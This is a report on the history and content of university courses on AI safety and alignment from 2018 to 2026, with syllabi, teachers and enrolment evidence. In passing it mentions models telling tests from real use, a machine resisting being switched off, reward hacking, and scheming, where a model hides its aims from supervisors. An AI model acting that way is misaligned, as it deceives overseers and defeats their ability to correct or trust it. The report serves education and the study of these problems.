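# University Courses on AI Alignment and Safety: Their History, Teachers and Content

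## What is a dedicated course on AI alignment or safety?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how to prevent it. The harm can range from unreliable behaviour in current systems to a loss of human control over more capable ones. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. Universities began to offer stand-alone courses on these subjects in the late 2010s, mostly as experimental seminars, and many more appeared after 2022.

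The definition of alignment leaves open whose intentions count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says they could be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. The choice matters because a chatbot that helps its user write a scam is aligned with that user but harmful to the people the scam reaches. Alignment alone therefore does not make a system safe, and much safety research, such as work on misuse, has little to do with alignment.

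### The technical ideas behind the syllabi

Developers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour. Reward misspecification occurs when that reward is a poor stand-in for what they want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it collects can score well by tipping out the bin and collecting the same rubbish again. A related failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the reward is sound. The system learns a goal that fits its training data, then pursues it in new situations where it is the wrong goal.

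Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lets developers train a model without writing the reward by hand. People compare the model's outputs, and developers train it to produce the kind that people prefer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the method is useful because, on complex language tasks, people can judge a good answer more easily than they can write one.

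That advantage disappears when the task is too hard for people to judge. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on such tasks. In one proposal, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself. A human who could not have checked the answer directly then decides whether the defence succeeded. Researchers can test such methods where a model knows more than its supervisor but less than an expert, who can then grade how well the supervision worked.

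Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They include red-teaming, in which testers pose as malicious users and try to make the model fail. Their weakness is that they measure only behaviour during tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Older methods showed roughly which parts of an input most influenced the output. Mechanistic interpretability, a newer branch, aims to give a fuller causal account of how the model computes the output from the input, which would help when good behaviour might be deceptive.

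### The test, and two ways to read it

In this report, a dedicated course is a university course that carries credit, has a member of the academic staff or an appointed instructor in charge, and takes AI safety or alignment as its main subject. The first two requirements exclude student reading groups and free online programmes, and the third excludes courses that only touch on safety. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), for example, describes an AI literacy course for a university community. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave one lecture in it on "AI Alignment and Existential Threats", but the series also covered planning, computer vision, robotics and misinformation.

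A course's credit and staffing are easy to check, but its subject is harder because researchers disagree about what AI safety covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two views. On what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harm from future systems. They argue that many researchers profess the first view but follow the second in practice, which leaves research on bias, privacy or misinformation at the margin of the field or outside it.

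They prefer the wider view because it explains what the accepted research programmes have in common. They also expect it to do more to reduce harm, since a field's boundaries affect which projects get priority and which experts policymakers listen to. This second reason is less secure because it depends on a prediction about how institutions behave. A field that admits everything can also lose focus.

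Recent documents differ in scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its priorities range from cyberattacks and biological weapons to child safety, users' mental health and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition had also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts.

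Because of the disagreement, the "main subject" of a course can be read broadly or narrowly. The broad reading includes any course on the safety of AI systems. The narrow reading includes only courses that substantially cover highly capable systems pursuing unintended goals. A seminar that covered only how to keep image classifiers reliable when someone tampers with their inputs would qualify under the broad reading but not the narrow one.

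The narrow reading covers only the problem that gave alignment its name, so it differs somewhat from the Catastrophic Conception. A terrorist who uses an AI system to design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe, but the system would be doing what its user intended. The narrow reading also leaves out some kinds of lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) grants that the literature usually ties loss of control closely to misalignment, but argues that people could also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

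Both interpretations require judgement. A syllabus shows how many weeks a teacher gave to a topic, but someone still has to decide how many weeks are substantial. A count of courses means little without the interpretation used to make it.

### A course that falls outside

"The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence" is a borderline case. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School taught it together in spring 2018. The syllabus (Ito and Zittrain, 2018) lists a weekend conference in early February, followed by six two-hour evening classes. These covered liability, algorithmic bias, ownership and control, explainability and accountability, and labour, with the last on ethics and "frontiers". For the final project, students proposed a solution to a problem in the field.

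The course clearly does not meet the narrow definition. One of the nine required readings for the opening weekend was "The Doomsday Invention", a 2015 *New Yorker* article about the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But no evening class focused on those dangers, and students read far more about questions such as whether courts should use software to predict reoffending and who pays when a self-driving car crashes.

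The course comes closer to qualifying on the broad reading. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count work on bias and on economic harm from automation as safety research, so at least two of the evenings have some claim to be about safety. But they exclude questions of power and legitimacy, and of justice for people harmed by AI systems, because work on these questions does not aim to reduce harm. Much of the course was about such questions, such as who owns the technology, who answers for it and how far states should regulate it. Preventing harm was one part of a course on law and governance, so the course does not meet the test on this reading either.

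If courses like the one at MIT and Harvard counted, they would far outnumber the safety courses, and the total would mostly measure the growth of ethics teaching. That course was part of a much larger movement. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites a crowdsourced list of more than 300 courses on technology ethics and notes that the two universities had launched a joint initiative on the ethics and governance of AI in 2017.

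### From trial run to degree requirement

New university courses are rarely permanent at first. In North America, they usually start under a special-topics number, which a department can reuse for new or one-off subjects. These courses need only light approval; under Boise State University's 2019 policy, for example, the department chair and the dean review the supporting documents, and the university's curriculum committee need not be involved initially. Grand Valley State University's *Special Topics Courses Policies* gives some typical reasons for offering one: a visiting teacher brings new expertise, student interest in a topic rises, or a department wants to gauge demand before it proposes a full course. All of these reasons apply to a young subject like AI safety.

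The second step is to teach the course again, but some universities limit how often a temporary course can be repeated. The same Grand Valley rules allow three offerings of a topic, but the department must submit a full course proposal if it wants the third. Miami University's *Special Topics Courses* policy generally requires approval of a permanent number before a third offering. Boise State is more lenient, and its committee may allow up to two more offerings after the first three. The University of Saskatchewan normally permits a topic twice in five years. A teacher who has run a successful seminar two or three times must therefore either do the paperwork for a permanent course or let the seminar lapse.

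In the third step, the course receives a permanent number and enters the regular curriculum and the catalogue. According to Kenyon College's *Special Topics Courses* page, the college's catalogue contains only permanently adopted courses, so special-topics seminars never appear in it. Counting courses from such catalogues would miss the experimental seminars, the form most early safety courses took.

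The last step is to make the course a degree requirement, and few new courses get that far. Saint Louis University's *Special Topic Courses* policy bars special-topics courses from programme requirements, though a student may substitute one for a required course. Drexel University's *Special Topics Courses* policy lets such a course meet a degree requirement only if the Provost's office approves.

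Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* that 37.9% of 66 undergraduate AI majors and 24.1% of 87 minors required a course on AI ethics as of April 2026. They had a category for "Responsible/Ethical AI" courses but none for safety, so it is unclear from these figures how many of the required courses dealt with safety in either sense. A new AI degree can take one to two years to get through a university's approval process, they note, and safety research changes a good deal in that time.

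### What students could do before

In August 2016, students who wanted to work on AI safety had to piece together their education from other subjects. *AI safety syllabus* (Leike, 2016) was a guide to doing so, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It was a list of background subjects, with textbooks and lectures for many of them, rather than the syllabus of a course. The subjects were machine learning, statistics, reinforcement learning, deep learning, classical AI, game theory and philosophy, followed by the less closely related formal logic, complexity theory and software verification. The reading list had no heading for safety itself. Leike warned that a reader's university might not teach some of the relevant areas, and suggested working through the books alone or looking for an online course in that case.

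His advice on degrees followed the same pattern. He advised undergraduates to study mathematics and computer science, and to choose a thesis supervisor who had time for them over a topic of their own, because pursuing their own ideas at that stage was risky and usually meant little supervision. Doctoral students should first become competent in machine learning or a neighbouring discipline and could then shift to safety, perhaps in the final one or two years. For research problems, he pointed to four research agendas, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Students following this advice would come to safety late, through papers and a willing supervisor. An April 2024 update instead refers readers to the alignment and governance curricula of AI Safety Fundamentals, because the field had moved on.

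Departments expanded their AI teaching quickly in the late 2010s. The AI Index, an annual report on AI data from Stanford University, surveyed 73 leading universities about their courses between November 2020 and January 2021, and 18 answered. *AI Education* (2021), a chapter of the report, shows that the number of undergraduate courses at those 18 that taught students to build or deploy a practical AI model rose from 102 in the academic year 2016–17 to 207 in 2019–20. The number of graduate courses of the same kind rose from 151 to 214.

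Ethics received less attention. According to AI Index's *Ethical Challenges of AI Applications* (2021), 11 of the 18 departments had hosted keynote events or panel discussions on AI ethics, while 7 reported a stand-alone course on the subject, in computer science or elsewhere in the university. The chapter also reports that 13 of 16 universities had some relevant offering, although it names 18 respondents. The survey is weak evidence about universities in general, because only a quarter of the universities replied and all of them were drawn from international rankings. It does suggest that even well-resourced institutions were more likely to host a talk on AI ethics than to offer a course.

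The survey provides almost no information about safety. AI Index defined AI ethics for respondents using 16 keywords, including "safety", "privacy", "fairness" and "consent". The first dedicated safety courses began in 2018, within the period the survey covered, but a department that ran one would have had to report it as an ethics course.

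## What were the first courses, from 2018 to 2022?

The earliest known dedicated courses were taught at three American universities in 2018. Columbia's began in January, Stanford's in April and Berkeley's probably in the autumn. All three had "safety" in the title but covered different problems. Columbia's course dealt mostly with the effects of AI on society, and Stanford's with making cars, robots and image classifiers dependable. Berkeley's was about controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system competent across a broad range of tasks.

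### Columbia: a reading course for computer scientists

Chad DeChant taught "AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy" (COMS W3995) twice a week in Columbia's computer science department. Students needed at least one advanced course in AI or a related subject, such as machine learning or robotics. In *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy*, DeChant (2018) warned them that his course would involve far more reading, writing and discussion than most in the department. He required three books: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines*, which is about how to build machines that can make moral decisions.

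The course began with Bostrom's book, covering its 15 chapters in four classes in January and February (Columbia University, 2018). DeChant paired the opening chapters with two other pieces, one by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and one by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Both argued against one premise of the case for worrying about superintelligence, the idea that machine intelligence will soon start to improve at a runaway pace (the "singularity").

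The course then turned to regulation and economics. The economist Joseph Stiglitz gave a guest lecture on how AI might affect incomes and employment. Several classes on fairness followed, with readings on software that screens reports of child maltreatment and on predictive policing in Chicago. Later classes covered autonomous weapons, European data protection law and whether robots could deserve moral consideration.

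Only two of the 27 classes before the final presentations had AI safety as their heading. For the one on 19 March, students read "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine has to infer what a person wants from what the person does. The other, on 9 April, had the computer scientist Jeannette Wing as guest lecturer and readings on formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. A class on explainability later in April included an early paper on interpretability.

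Students wrote a five- or six-page paper in the first half of the course and later sat a take-home exam. For the final project, they could write a 10- to 12-page research paper or do something that involved coding, and everyone gave a five-minute presentation of their work. Neither the course page nor the schedule gives an enrolment figure.

The course only just meets the broad definition. Its classes on superintelligence, bias, job losses, weapons and technical safety all dealt with harm from AI, and they made up a little over half of the total. Five of the 27 classes, the four on Bostrom and the one on 19 March, covered highly capable systems or systems that pursue the wrong goal. Whether the course meets the narrow definition depends on whether five classes count as substantial.

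### Stanford: talks on dependable machines

Dorsa Sadigh's "Seminar on AI Safety" (CS 521) met for 90 minutes on Thursdays, with a different guest almost every week. Sadigh (2018) described its subject as the challenges of designing "safe and verified AI-based systems". For credit, students had to attend six of eight talks, since the first and last of the ten sessions did not count. Sadigh listed no other requirement and set no reading. Two speakers cancelled, including one of the eight that counted, so students could miss only one of the remaining seven talks unless she relaxed the rule.

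Cars were the most common subject. A director of engineering at Lyft opened the series with a talk on the difficulties of putting self-driving cars on the road. Ken Shotts, a political economist at Stanford's business school, asked who should decide how far a car protects its passengers at the expense of other people. James Kapinski of Toyota's research institute presented two ways of checking a vehicle that relies on neural networks. Engineers can search for situations where the system fails, or they can try to prove that it will not fail. For the proof, software learns a candidate safety certificate from simulations, and an automated reasoning tool then checks it. The search is easier, but finding no failures does not show that the system is safe.

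Other speakers applied similar standards to other problems. Claire Tomlin of Berkeley calculates which states an aircraft or drone could reach, so that its controller can avoid a collision even while the machine is still learning. Harini Kannan of Google Brain spoke about adversarial examples, images altered very slightly so that a classifier misidentifies them. Florian Tramèr, a doctoral student at Stanford, explained how cryptography can assure customers that a cloud provider has not tampered with their model or read their data.

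Two talks were about more capable systems. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, spoke on 3 May about learning rewards. He began by explaining that reinforcement learning works well when success is easy to measure, as in a board game, but that making good policy or choosing which news to read has no simple score. He warned that if the technology improved only at hitting simple targets, it could become extremely good at pursuing profit or user engagement while people got no better at working out what they wanted. He then covered early work on RLHF and on what researchers now call scalable oversight.

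Two weeks later Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the Supreme Court of California, discussed regulating AGI development, which he expected to be enormously difficult. A regulator would need a way to detect the research and credible sanctions against violators. He was also interested in building parts of a standard into widely used technology.

The seminar easily meets the broad definition but probably not the narrow one, since only Christiano's talk dealt directly with systems that pursue the wrong goal. Most of the programme concerned vehicles and classifiers, but the seminar also introduced students to a line of research that later became central to the subject.

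### Berkeley: keeping control of AGI

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell taught "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence" at Berkeley, probably in autumn 2018 and under the number CS 294-149. The course is much less well documented than the other two. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, confirms the title and teachers in a list of courses that it did not fund but would have been excited to fund. The list does not give the date or number, and the readings, assessment and enrolment are also unconfirmed.

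The course's place on the list hints at its content, because Open Philanthropy wanted to support alignment courses that discussed the risks, especially existential ones, and showed how technical AI research is relevant to them. But the list also includes courses on economic growth and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, so being listed does not prove that a course fitted that description.

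The teachers' research is a better guide. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016 and directed it. Critch became its first research scientist in March 2018, according to *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. CHAI's work starts from what it calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume that it is correct. This is how reward misspecification arises. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) gives the example of social media algorithms that push users towards extremes to maximise engagement.

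CHAI instead proposed designing machines to help people get the future they prefer. Such a machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence. This uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction, which a machine certain of its objective would lack. If a person reaches for the off switch, that suggests the machine's plan was bad, so a machine designed to help will let the person press it.

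Russell acknowledges a weakness in this argument. A machine with faulty initial assumptions could wrongly conclude that it knows exactly what people want, and could then resist being switched off. In related work, researchers at CHAI found that perfect obedience is not ideal either, because people sometimes give instructions that work against their own preferences.

These ideas come from the research centre rather than the course, and do not show what Critch and Russell assigned. But the title leaves little doubt about the subject. Of the three 2018 courses, only Berkeley's clearly meets the narrow definition.

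### Three ideas of safety

A self-driving car illustrates the differences. A student at Columbia would have been well prepared to ask who pays when the car injures someone and what happens to people who drive for a living. A student at Stanford would naturally have asked whether engineers could prove that the car would stay on the road when its cameras misread a sign. One at CHAI would have asked whether the car had the right objective, and whether it would let a passenger stop it if it didn't.

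Solving one of these problems can leave the others untouched. A car can meet its specification perfectly when the specification itself is wrong, and a car that correctly infers what its passengers want can still put taxi drivers out of work. It is therefore hard to tell what a course from this period covered from the words "AI safety" in its name.

The boundaries were not strict, however. Students at Columbia read the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning from Russell's group at Berkeley. Columbia's reading list also included "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence", which Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley co-wrote, and Sadigh recommended a talk of the same title that Seshia gave at Stanford. Teachers already had a small shared literature in early 2018, and they emphasised different parts of it.

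The courses seem to have started independently. The resources page of Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* links to seven related courses, including Ito and Zittrain's and one at Stanford on the philosophy, ethics and impact of AI. All seven were about ethics, fairness or technology and society. The page doesn't list Sadigh's seminar, which ran the same spring, but DeChant may have compiled the list before her course began.

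### The "AI Pavilion" seminar

A fourth course from 2018 was "How will Artificial Intelligence change Humanity?" (PAVS 4500), a seminar that David Evans, a professor of computer science, taught at the University of Virginia that autumn. The Pavilion seminars are for third- and fourth-year students of any subject, and Evans required no background in computing. The course's website is called "AI Pavilion", which makes the course easy to mistake for one on safety.

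The class met for two and a half hours on Mondays. In *How will Artificial Intelligence change Humanity?*, Evans (2018) chose Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the main books for the first part and let the rest depend on the students' interests. Students posted short responses to the readings on Reddit and wrote two papers, one on an effect AI had already had and one on the future. Evans expected the final paper to count for about half of a typical grade, and the first paper and class contributions for about a quarter each. But he promised an A to anyone who did excellent work in one of these areas and acceptable work in the others.

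Evans's course is the only 2018 course with a good record of its size. He capped it at 15 students and named 15 when he divided the class into groups in October. The course blog, *Final Papers* (2018), lists 13 papers at the end of term.

For the week headed "AI Control Problem", students read a conversation in which Barack Obama joked to Joi Ito that someone should stay close to the power cord in case a machine got out of hand. Evans asked them to compare it with a chapter of Bostrom. The conversation was a good choice because the joke relies on the assumption that a capable machine would let someone pull the plug, which CHAI researchers examined in their work on off switches.

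In other weeks the class discussed fairness, malicious uses of AI and the television series *Black Mirror*, and a sociologist visited to talk about work that depends on human connection. Students wrote their final papers about smart speakers, autonomous weapons, universal basic income and artificial companions for the elderly, and none of the 13 titles refers to the control problem. The seminar meets neither definition of a dedicated course, because its subject was how AI would affect human life in general, and safety was a small part of that.

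In his proposal, also titled *How will Artificial Intelligence change Humanity?* and apparently from late 2017, Evans wrote that he knew of no similar course at any institution. He planned to cover the topic from historical, technical, social and humanist perspectives, with readings ranging from Edgar Allan Poe on a chess-playing machine to Bertrand Russell on idleness. The proposal did not include Bostrom, who appeared in the syllabus only later.

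### Russell's course on deciding for many people

In spring 2020, Russell taught a graduate course at Berkeley with professors of economics and philosophy. According to his 2020 report, the course was mainly about making decisions on behalf of many people. The report does not include the course's title, reading list or enrolment.

The course addressed a gap in CHAI's earlier work. In the basic model, one machine learns what one person wants, but a real system may affect millions of people who want incompatible things. Alignment then requires some way of combining their preferences. Moral philosophers and economists had studied this problem long before computer scientists did, which probably explains the choice of co-teachers.

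In this period CHAI drew on economics by extending a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to people with different beliefs. Harsanyi had considered groups whose members all choose consistently when outcomes are uncertain. He proved that if the group is also consistent, and always agrees with its members when they are unanimous, it must act as though it were maximising a weighted sum of their individual interests. The classic version assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen, which is often untrue in practice. Two farmers may both want to protect their crops, but if one expects a drought and the other a flood, they will want a machine to manage the reservoir differently. CHAI was also working on mechanism design, specifically rules that give people a reason to report their preferences honestly.

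It is unclear from Russell's description whether this was a dedicated course. If the class treated AI as the decision-maker throughout, it addressed a central part of alignment, which is whose intentions a system should follow. If AI was only one application among several, it was a course on social choice.

### Was there a gap after 2018?

Very few courses are on record for the next four years. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, planned a course for spring 2019 called "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work…and of Humanity". He told the university that he expected machines to be better than people at nearly everything by the second half of the century. Judging by its title, though, the course was more about economics than safety.

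*EA syllabi and teaching materials* (Wise, 2018), a running list of courses on effective altruism and related subjects, includes several from 2018 to 2022 on the long-term future or global catastrophe. In spring 2021, for example, the University of Chicago offered "Are We Doomed? Confronting the End of the World" and Yale offered "Ethics and the Future". Oxford had a course on global priorities research in 2019. Alignment itself appears in the list as a reading group at MIT in autumn 2019 and, for 2022, as Richard Ngo's "AGI Safety Fundamentals", a curriculum without university credit.

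Other evidence points the same way. According to one forum post, which The Nonlinear Library turned into a podcast episode, the usual advice to beginners in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work. Near the end of the period, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* claimed that nobody had yet designed a safety course in the way universities usually do, with lectures, readings and assignments. That was not quite true, given what DeChant had done at Columbia. But the announcement came from people who worked on safety education, and if they had not heard of the earlier courses, few others are likely to have.

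Roger Grosse taught a graduate course on alignment at Toronto in winter 2024. In *About This Course* (2024), he tells his students that, to the best of his knowledge, this is the fifth time a major university has taught the subject as a regular course, and that all but one of the others began within the previous six months. By his count, then, there had been only one regular alignment course before mid-2023. He does not name it, but Berkeley's is an obvious candidate.

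Grosse was counting alignment courses, which would explain why he left out Columbia's and Stanford's. He could also count only the courses he had heard of, and informal lists have the same limitation. The later entries of *EA syllabi and teaching materials* include Harvard's 2025 course on AI safety but not Grosse's course. When *Call for suggestions* asked for ideas for a new safety course, readers recommended recent ones at Princeton, Toronto and Stanford. Recent courses are easier to remember and still have working web pages.

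There are also reasons to think the shortage was real. Several of the people best placed to teach alignment were still finishing their training. Russell (2022) reports in *CHAI Progress Report* that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fernández Fisac, both former members of the centre, became assistant professors at MIT and Princeton only in July 2021. CHAI had also chosen to reach students through a general AI textbook, because it wanted safety to become a normal part of AI research rather than the concern of a small separate community. The 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, covers the dangers of fixed objectives and CHAI's proposed alternative. Russell reports that almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the book. Many students may therefore have met the control problem in an ordinary AI course, although it is impossible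 to know how many teachers assigned those pages.

The gap is therefore probably real for regular courses on alignment. It is less certain for one-off seminars, which often aren't listed in a university's catalogue and leave no record once their web pages are gone. It is least certain for safety in the broad sense, because a course on verification or adversarial examples could easily have had a title that didn't mention safety. Most of this evidence also comes from the United States, so it doesn't rule out a seminar in Canada, Britain or Australia that American teachers never heard about.

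## How far have the courses spread since 2022?

Between autumn 2023 and autumn 2026, at least 12 universities in five countries offered dedicated courses on AI safety or alignment. The table lists 15 such courses, found through web searches and one published survey. All meet the broad definition. The last column shows which also meet the narrow definition, which requires substantial coverage of highly capable systems that pursue unintended goals.

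The list is a minimum, and it leaves out courses whose university or term is unknown. Each date is for the earliest offering on record, which may not have been the first. For example, Stanford had a full schedule for CS 120 in autumn 2024 but may have taught it earlier.

| Earliest known term | University | Number | Title | Level | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Princeton | COS 597Q | AI Safety & Alignment | Graduate, open to undergraduates | Yes |
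| Winter 2024 | Toronto | – | AI Alignment | Graduate | Yes |
| 2024 | Shibaura Institute of Technology (probably) | – | Seven-week course on generative AI and its safety | Graduate, open to exchange undergraduates | Probably |
| Autumn 2024 | Stanford | CS 120 | Introduction to AI Safety | Undergraduate | Unclear |
| Spring 2025 | Princeton | COS 598A | AI Safety & Alignment | Advanced seminar | Yes |
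| 2025 | Carnegie Mellon | 15-783 | Trustworthy AI: Theory and Practice | Graduate | No |
| Autumn 2025 | Harvard | CS 2881R | AI Safety | Graduate | Yes |
| Autumn 2025 | UC San Diego | DSC 291 | Safety in Generative AI | Graduate | Unclear |
| October 2025 | Oxford | – | AI Safety and Alignment | Doctoral | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | MIT | 6.S051 / 17.S917 | AI Alignment: Moral, Political, and Computational Foundations | Undergraduate | Probably not |
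| Spring 2026 | UMass Amherst | CS 690S | AI Alignment | Graduate | Unclear |
| Summer 2026 | Tübingen | ML-4xxx | AI Safety | Master's | Unclear |
| Summer 2026 | Oldenburg | 2.01.812 | Theoretical Foundations of AI Safety | Master's | Unclear |
| Autumn 2026 | Toronto | MAT1510 | Mathematics for AI Safety | Graduate | Yes |
| Autumn 2026 | UMass Amherst | COMPSCI 684 | Trustworthy & Responsible AI | Graduate | No |

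One course in the table dates from 2023, three from 2024, five from 2025 and six from 2026. The growth is probably real, but these figures are a poor guide to its pace because older course pages are more likely to have disappeared and some courses may be older than their dates suggest. UMass Amherst's *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI (formerly CS 690F)* (2026), for instance, used to have a different number, so it probably ran before autumn 2026.

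Princeton's two entries also overlap. Hazan's *AI Safety & Alignment* describes an advanced seminar for graduate students and for undergraduates with a strong background in machine learning. His *Teaching* page dates it to autumn 2023. Henderson (2025), in *COS 598A*, used the same title and most of the same opening questions, but asked about "safety risks" where Hazan had asked about "existential and social risks". Anyone counting by subject rather than course number could treat the two as one course.

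Most of the courses are for graduate students. Only Stanford's CS 120 and MIT's course are mainly for undergraduates, and both are open to people from outside computer science. MIT's *Spring 2026 Subjects* (2026) lists the alignment course as open to everyone, though some knowledge of algorithms and probability helps. Stanford (2024) built CS 120 around technical research papers but offered an optional class on the basics of machine learning in the first week.

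The courses outside North America came later and vary more in form. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a course the three developed at a private science and engineering university in Japan, evidently Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo, where two of them work. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) describes Oxford's course, which Barez taught in five days. Any Oxford student could attend the lectures, but only doctoral students from one training programme did the labs and wrote the report needed to pass. The course therefore meets the credit requirement only for those doctoral students, if it does at all.

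In Germany, Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping announced a full semester of lectures and exercises at Tübingen, worth six credits (*AI Safety*, 2026). The University of Oldenburg offered a seminar, *Theoretical Foundations of AI Safety* (2026), but may not have taught it, since the listing gives an expected enrolment of 12 and an actual enrolment of 1.

Six of the 15 courses clearly meet the narrow definition. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) is one, because its schedule includes classes on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up AI research, and on scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people supervising it. MIT's course probably does not meet the definition, although it has "alignment" in its title. Its students learn how to find out what people value and how to build those values into AI when people disagree. This is a central problem of alignment, but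 it arises for simple systems as much as for highly capable ones.

The remaining courses are harder to classify. In *CS 690S* at UMass Amherst, Niekum (2026) devoted five of his 23 topic classes to reward hacking, corrigibility (a system's willingness to accept correction), AI risks, deception and scalable oversight. Most of the others covered ways machines learn from people. *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* at UC San Diego (Wang, 2025) focuses on the safety of generative models, and the Tübingen course similarly focuses on language models and AI agents. A course on either subject could spend a lot of time on unintended goals or very little.

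### Was Toronto's course the fifth?

By Roger Grosse's count, his winter 2024 course at Toronto was the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course, and three of the earlier four were no more than six months old.

| Course | First known term | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, "AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy" | Spring 2018 | Yes | Unclear |
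| Stanford, "Seminar on AI Safety" | Spring 2018 | Yes | Probably not |
| Berkeley, "Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence" | Probably autumn 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Utah, "Human-AI Alignment" | Autumn 2022 | Yes | Unclear |
| Princeton, "AI Safety & Alignment" | Autumn 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| A philosophy department, "Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future" | Autumn 2023 | Yes | Probably |
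| Toronto, "AI Alignment" | Winter 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Toronto's course was at least the seventh under the broad definition. Under the narrow one, it was the third if only the clear cases count, the fourth if the philosophy course is included, and the sixth if Columbia's and Utah's are also included. Grosse was counting alignment courses, and his figure of five is reasonable since it falls within the narrow range. It would be too low for safety courses.

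Utah's course is the most likely to cause disagreement. Brown (2022) defined the subject of *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* as getting AI systems to do what people actually want, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. But Brown's autumn 2023 schedule was mostly about how machines, particularly robots, can learn from demonstrations, corrections and preferences. Excluding the introduction and project presentations, five of its 25 classes dealt directly with alignment, misspecified rewards or existential risk. Grosse might have known of this course and considered it a course on human–robot interaction.

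Utah's case also matters because Grosse counted how many times the subject had been taught. Brown was teaching the Utah course for at least the second time in autumn 2023. Counting each offering separately would raise the broad total before Toronto's course to seven.

The second half of Grosse's statement is harder to confirm. He mentions three courses from the previous six months, but only two are on record, one at Princeton and one in a philosophy department. The forum post *I designed an AI safety course for a philosophy department* describes the plan for the second, which was to focus on AI risk and safety. A computer scientist might easily have missed the philosophy course.

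Another candidate is Stanford's "Aligning Superintelligence" (MS&E 338), which fits the narrow definition better than any other course here. According to Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, the course leaves out misuse, bias, misinformation and conflicts between people's preferences to concentrate on whether a superintelligence would do what its operator intends. The course page is undated, but it was probably written after May 2023, because it refers to people who want AI risk treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which echoes a public statement from that month. If the course ran that autumn, then Berkeley, Princeton, the philosophy department and Stanford would account for the four courses Grosse described. This is a guess, and other combinations could produce the same total.

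Other courses could raise the count. A commenter on the philosophy post knew people who had taught a similar course at the University of North Carolina in earlier years. Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Indiana has a schedule for a course on the impact of AGI, with classes on controlling it, on alignment and on "provably beneficial AI". The schedule gives no year, but it lists 9 September as a Monday, which fits both 2019 and 2024. If the year was 2019, the course falls in the apparent gap after 2018 and Grosse missed it.

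In autumn 2023, Adam Elga and a colleague taught a Princeton philosophy seminar called "Longtermism, Existential Risk, and the Future of Humanity" (*New Princeton course on longtermism*, 2023), with support from an Open Philanthropy grant. It shared some concerns with AI safety courses but does not count as one, because AI was one of several dangers it covered.

The definition affects how the history looks as well as how many courses count. Under the narrow definition, three clear or probable courses preceded Toronto's, and two of them began in autumn 2023, so alignment teaching seems to have started almost from nothing that year. Under the broad definition, six courses preceded Toronto's, including the same two, and 2023 looks more like a revival.

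### Why did the number grow?

Several teachers have explained why they thought their course was needed. Grosse wrote that AI research had mostly been about making things work, and that rapid progress now made it necessary to ask what would happen if that research succeeded. He thought that systems built in the next few years might pursue goals without human oversight. Barak (2025) gave students at Harvard and MIT a similar reason in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, writing that there was a significant chance that AI would profoundly change the world in the coming years and decades.

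Other teachers had their own students in mind. Levine (2023) pointed out in *Math (education) for AI safety* that many mathematics majors will go on to build AI, and he wanted to encourage them to think about the moral side of that work. Phan and colleagues were concerned that students were using generative AI before they had heard of AI safety. They also saw a gap in Japan, where universities offered courses on AI ethics but few that taught students to analyse how a system might fail.

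These statements explain why individual teachers acted, but explanations of why so many acted at about the same time are mostly inference.

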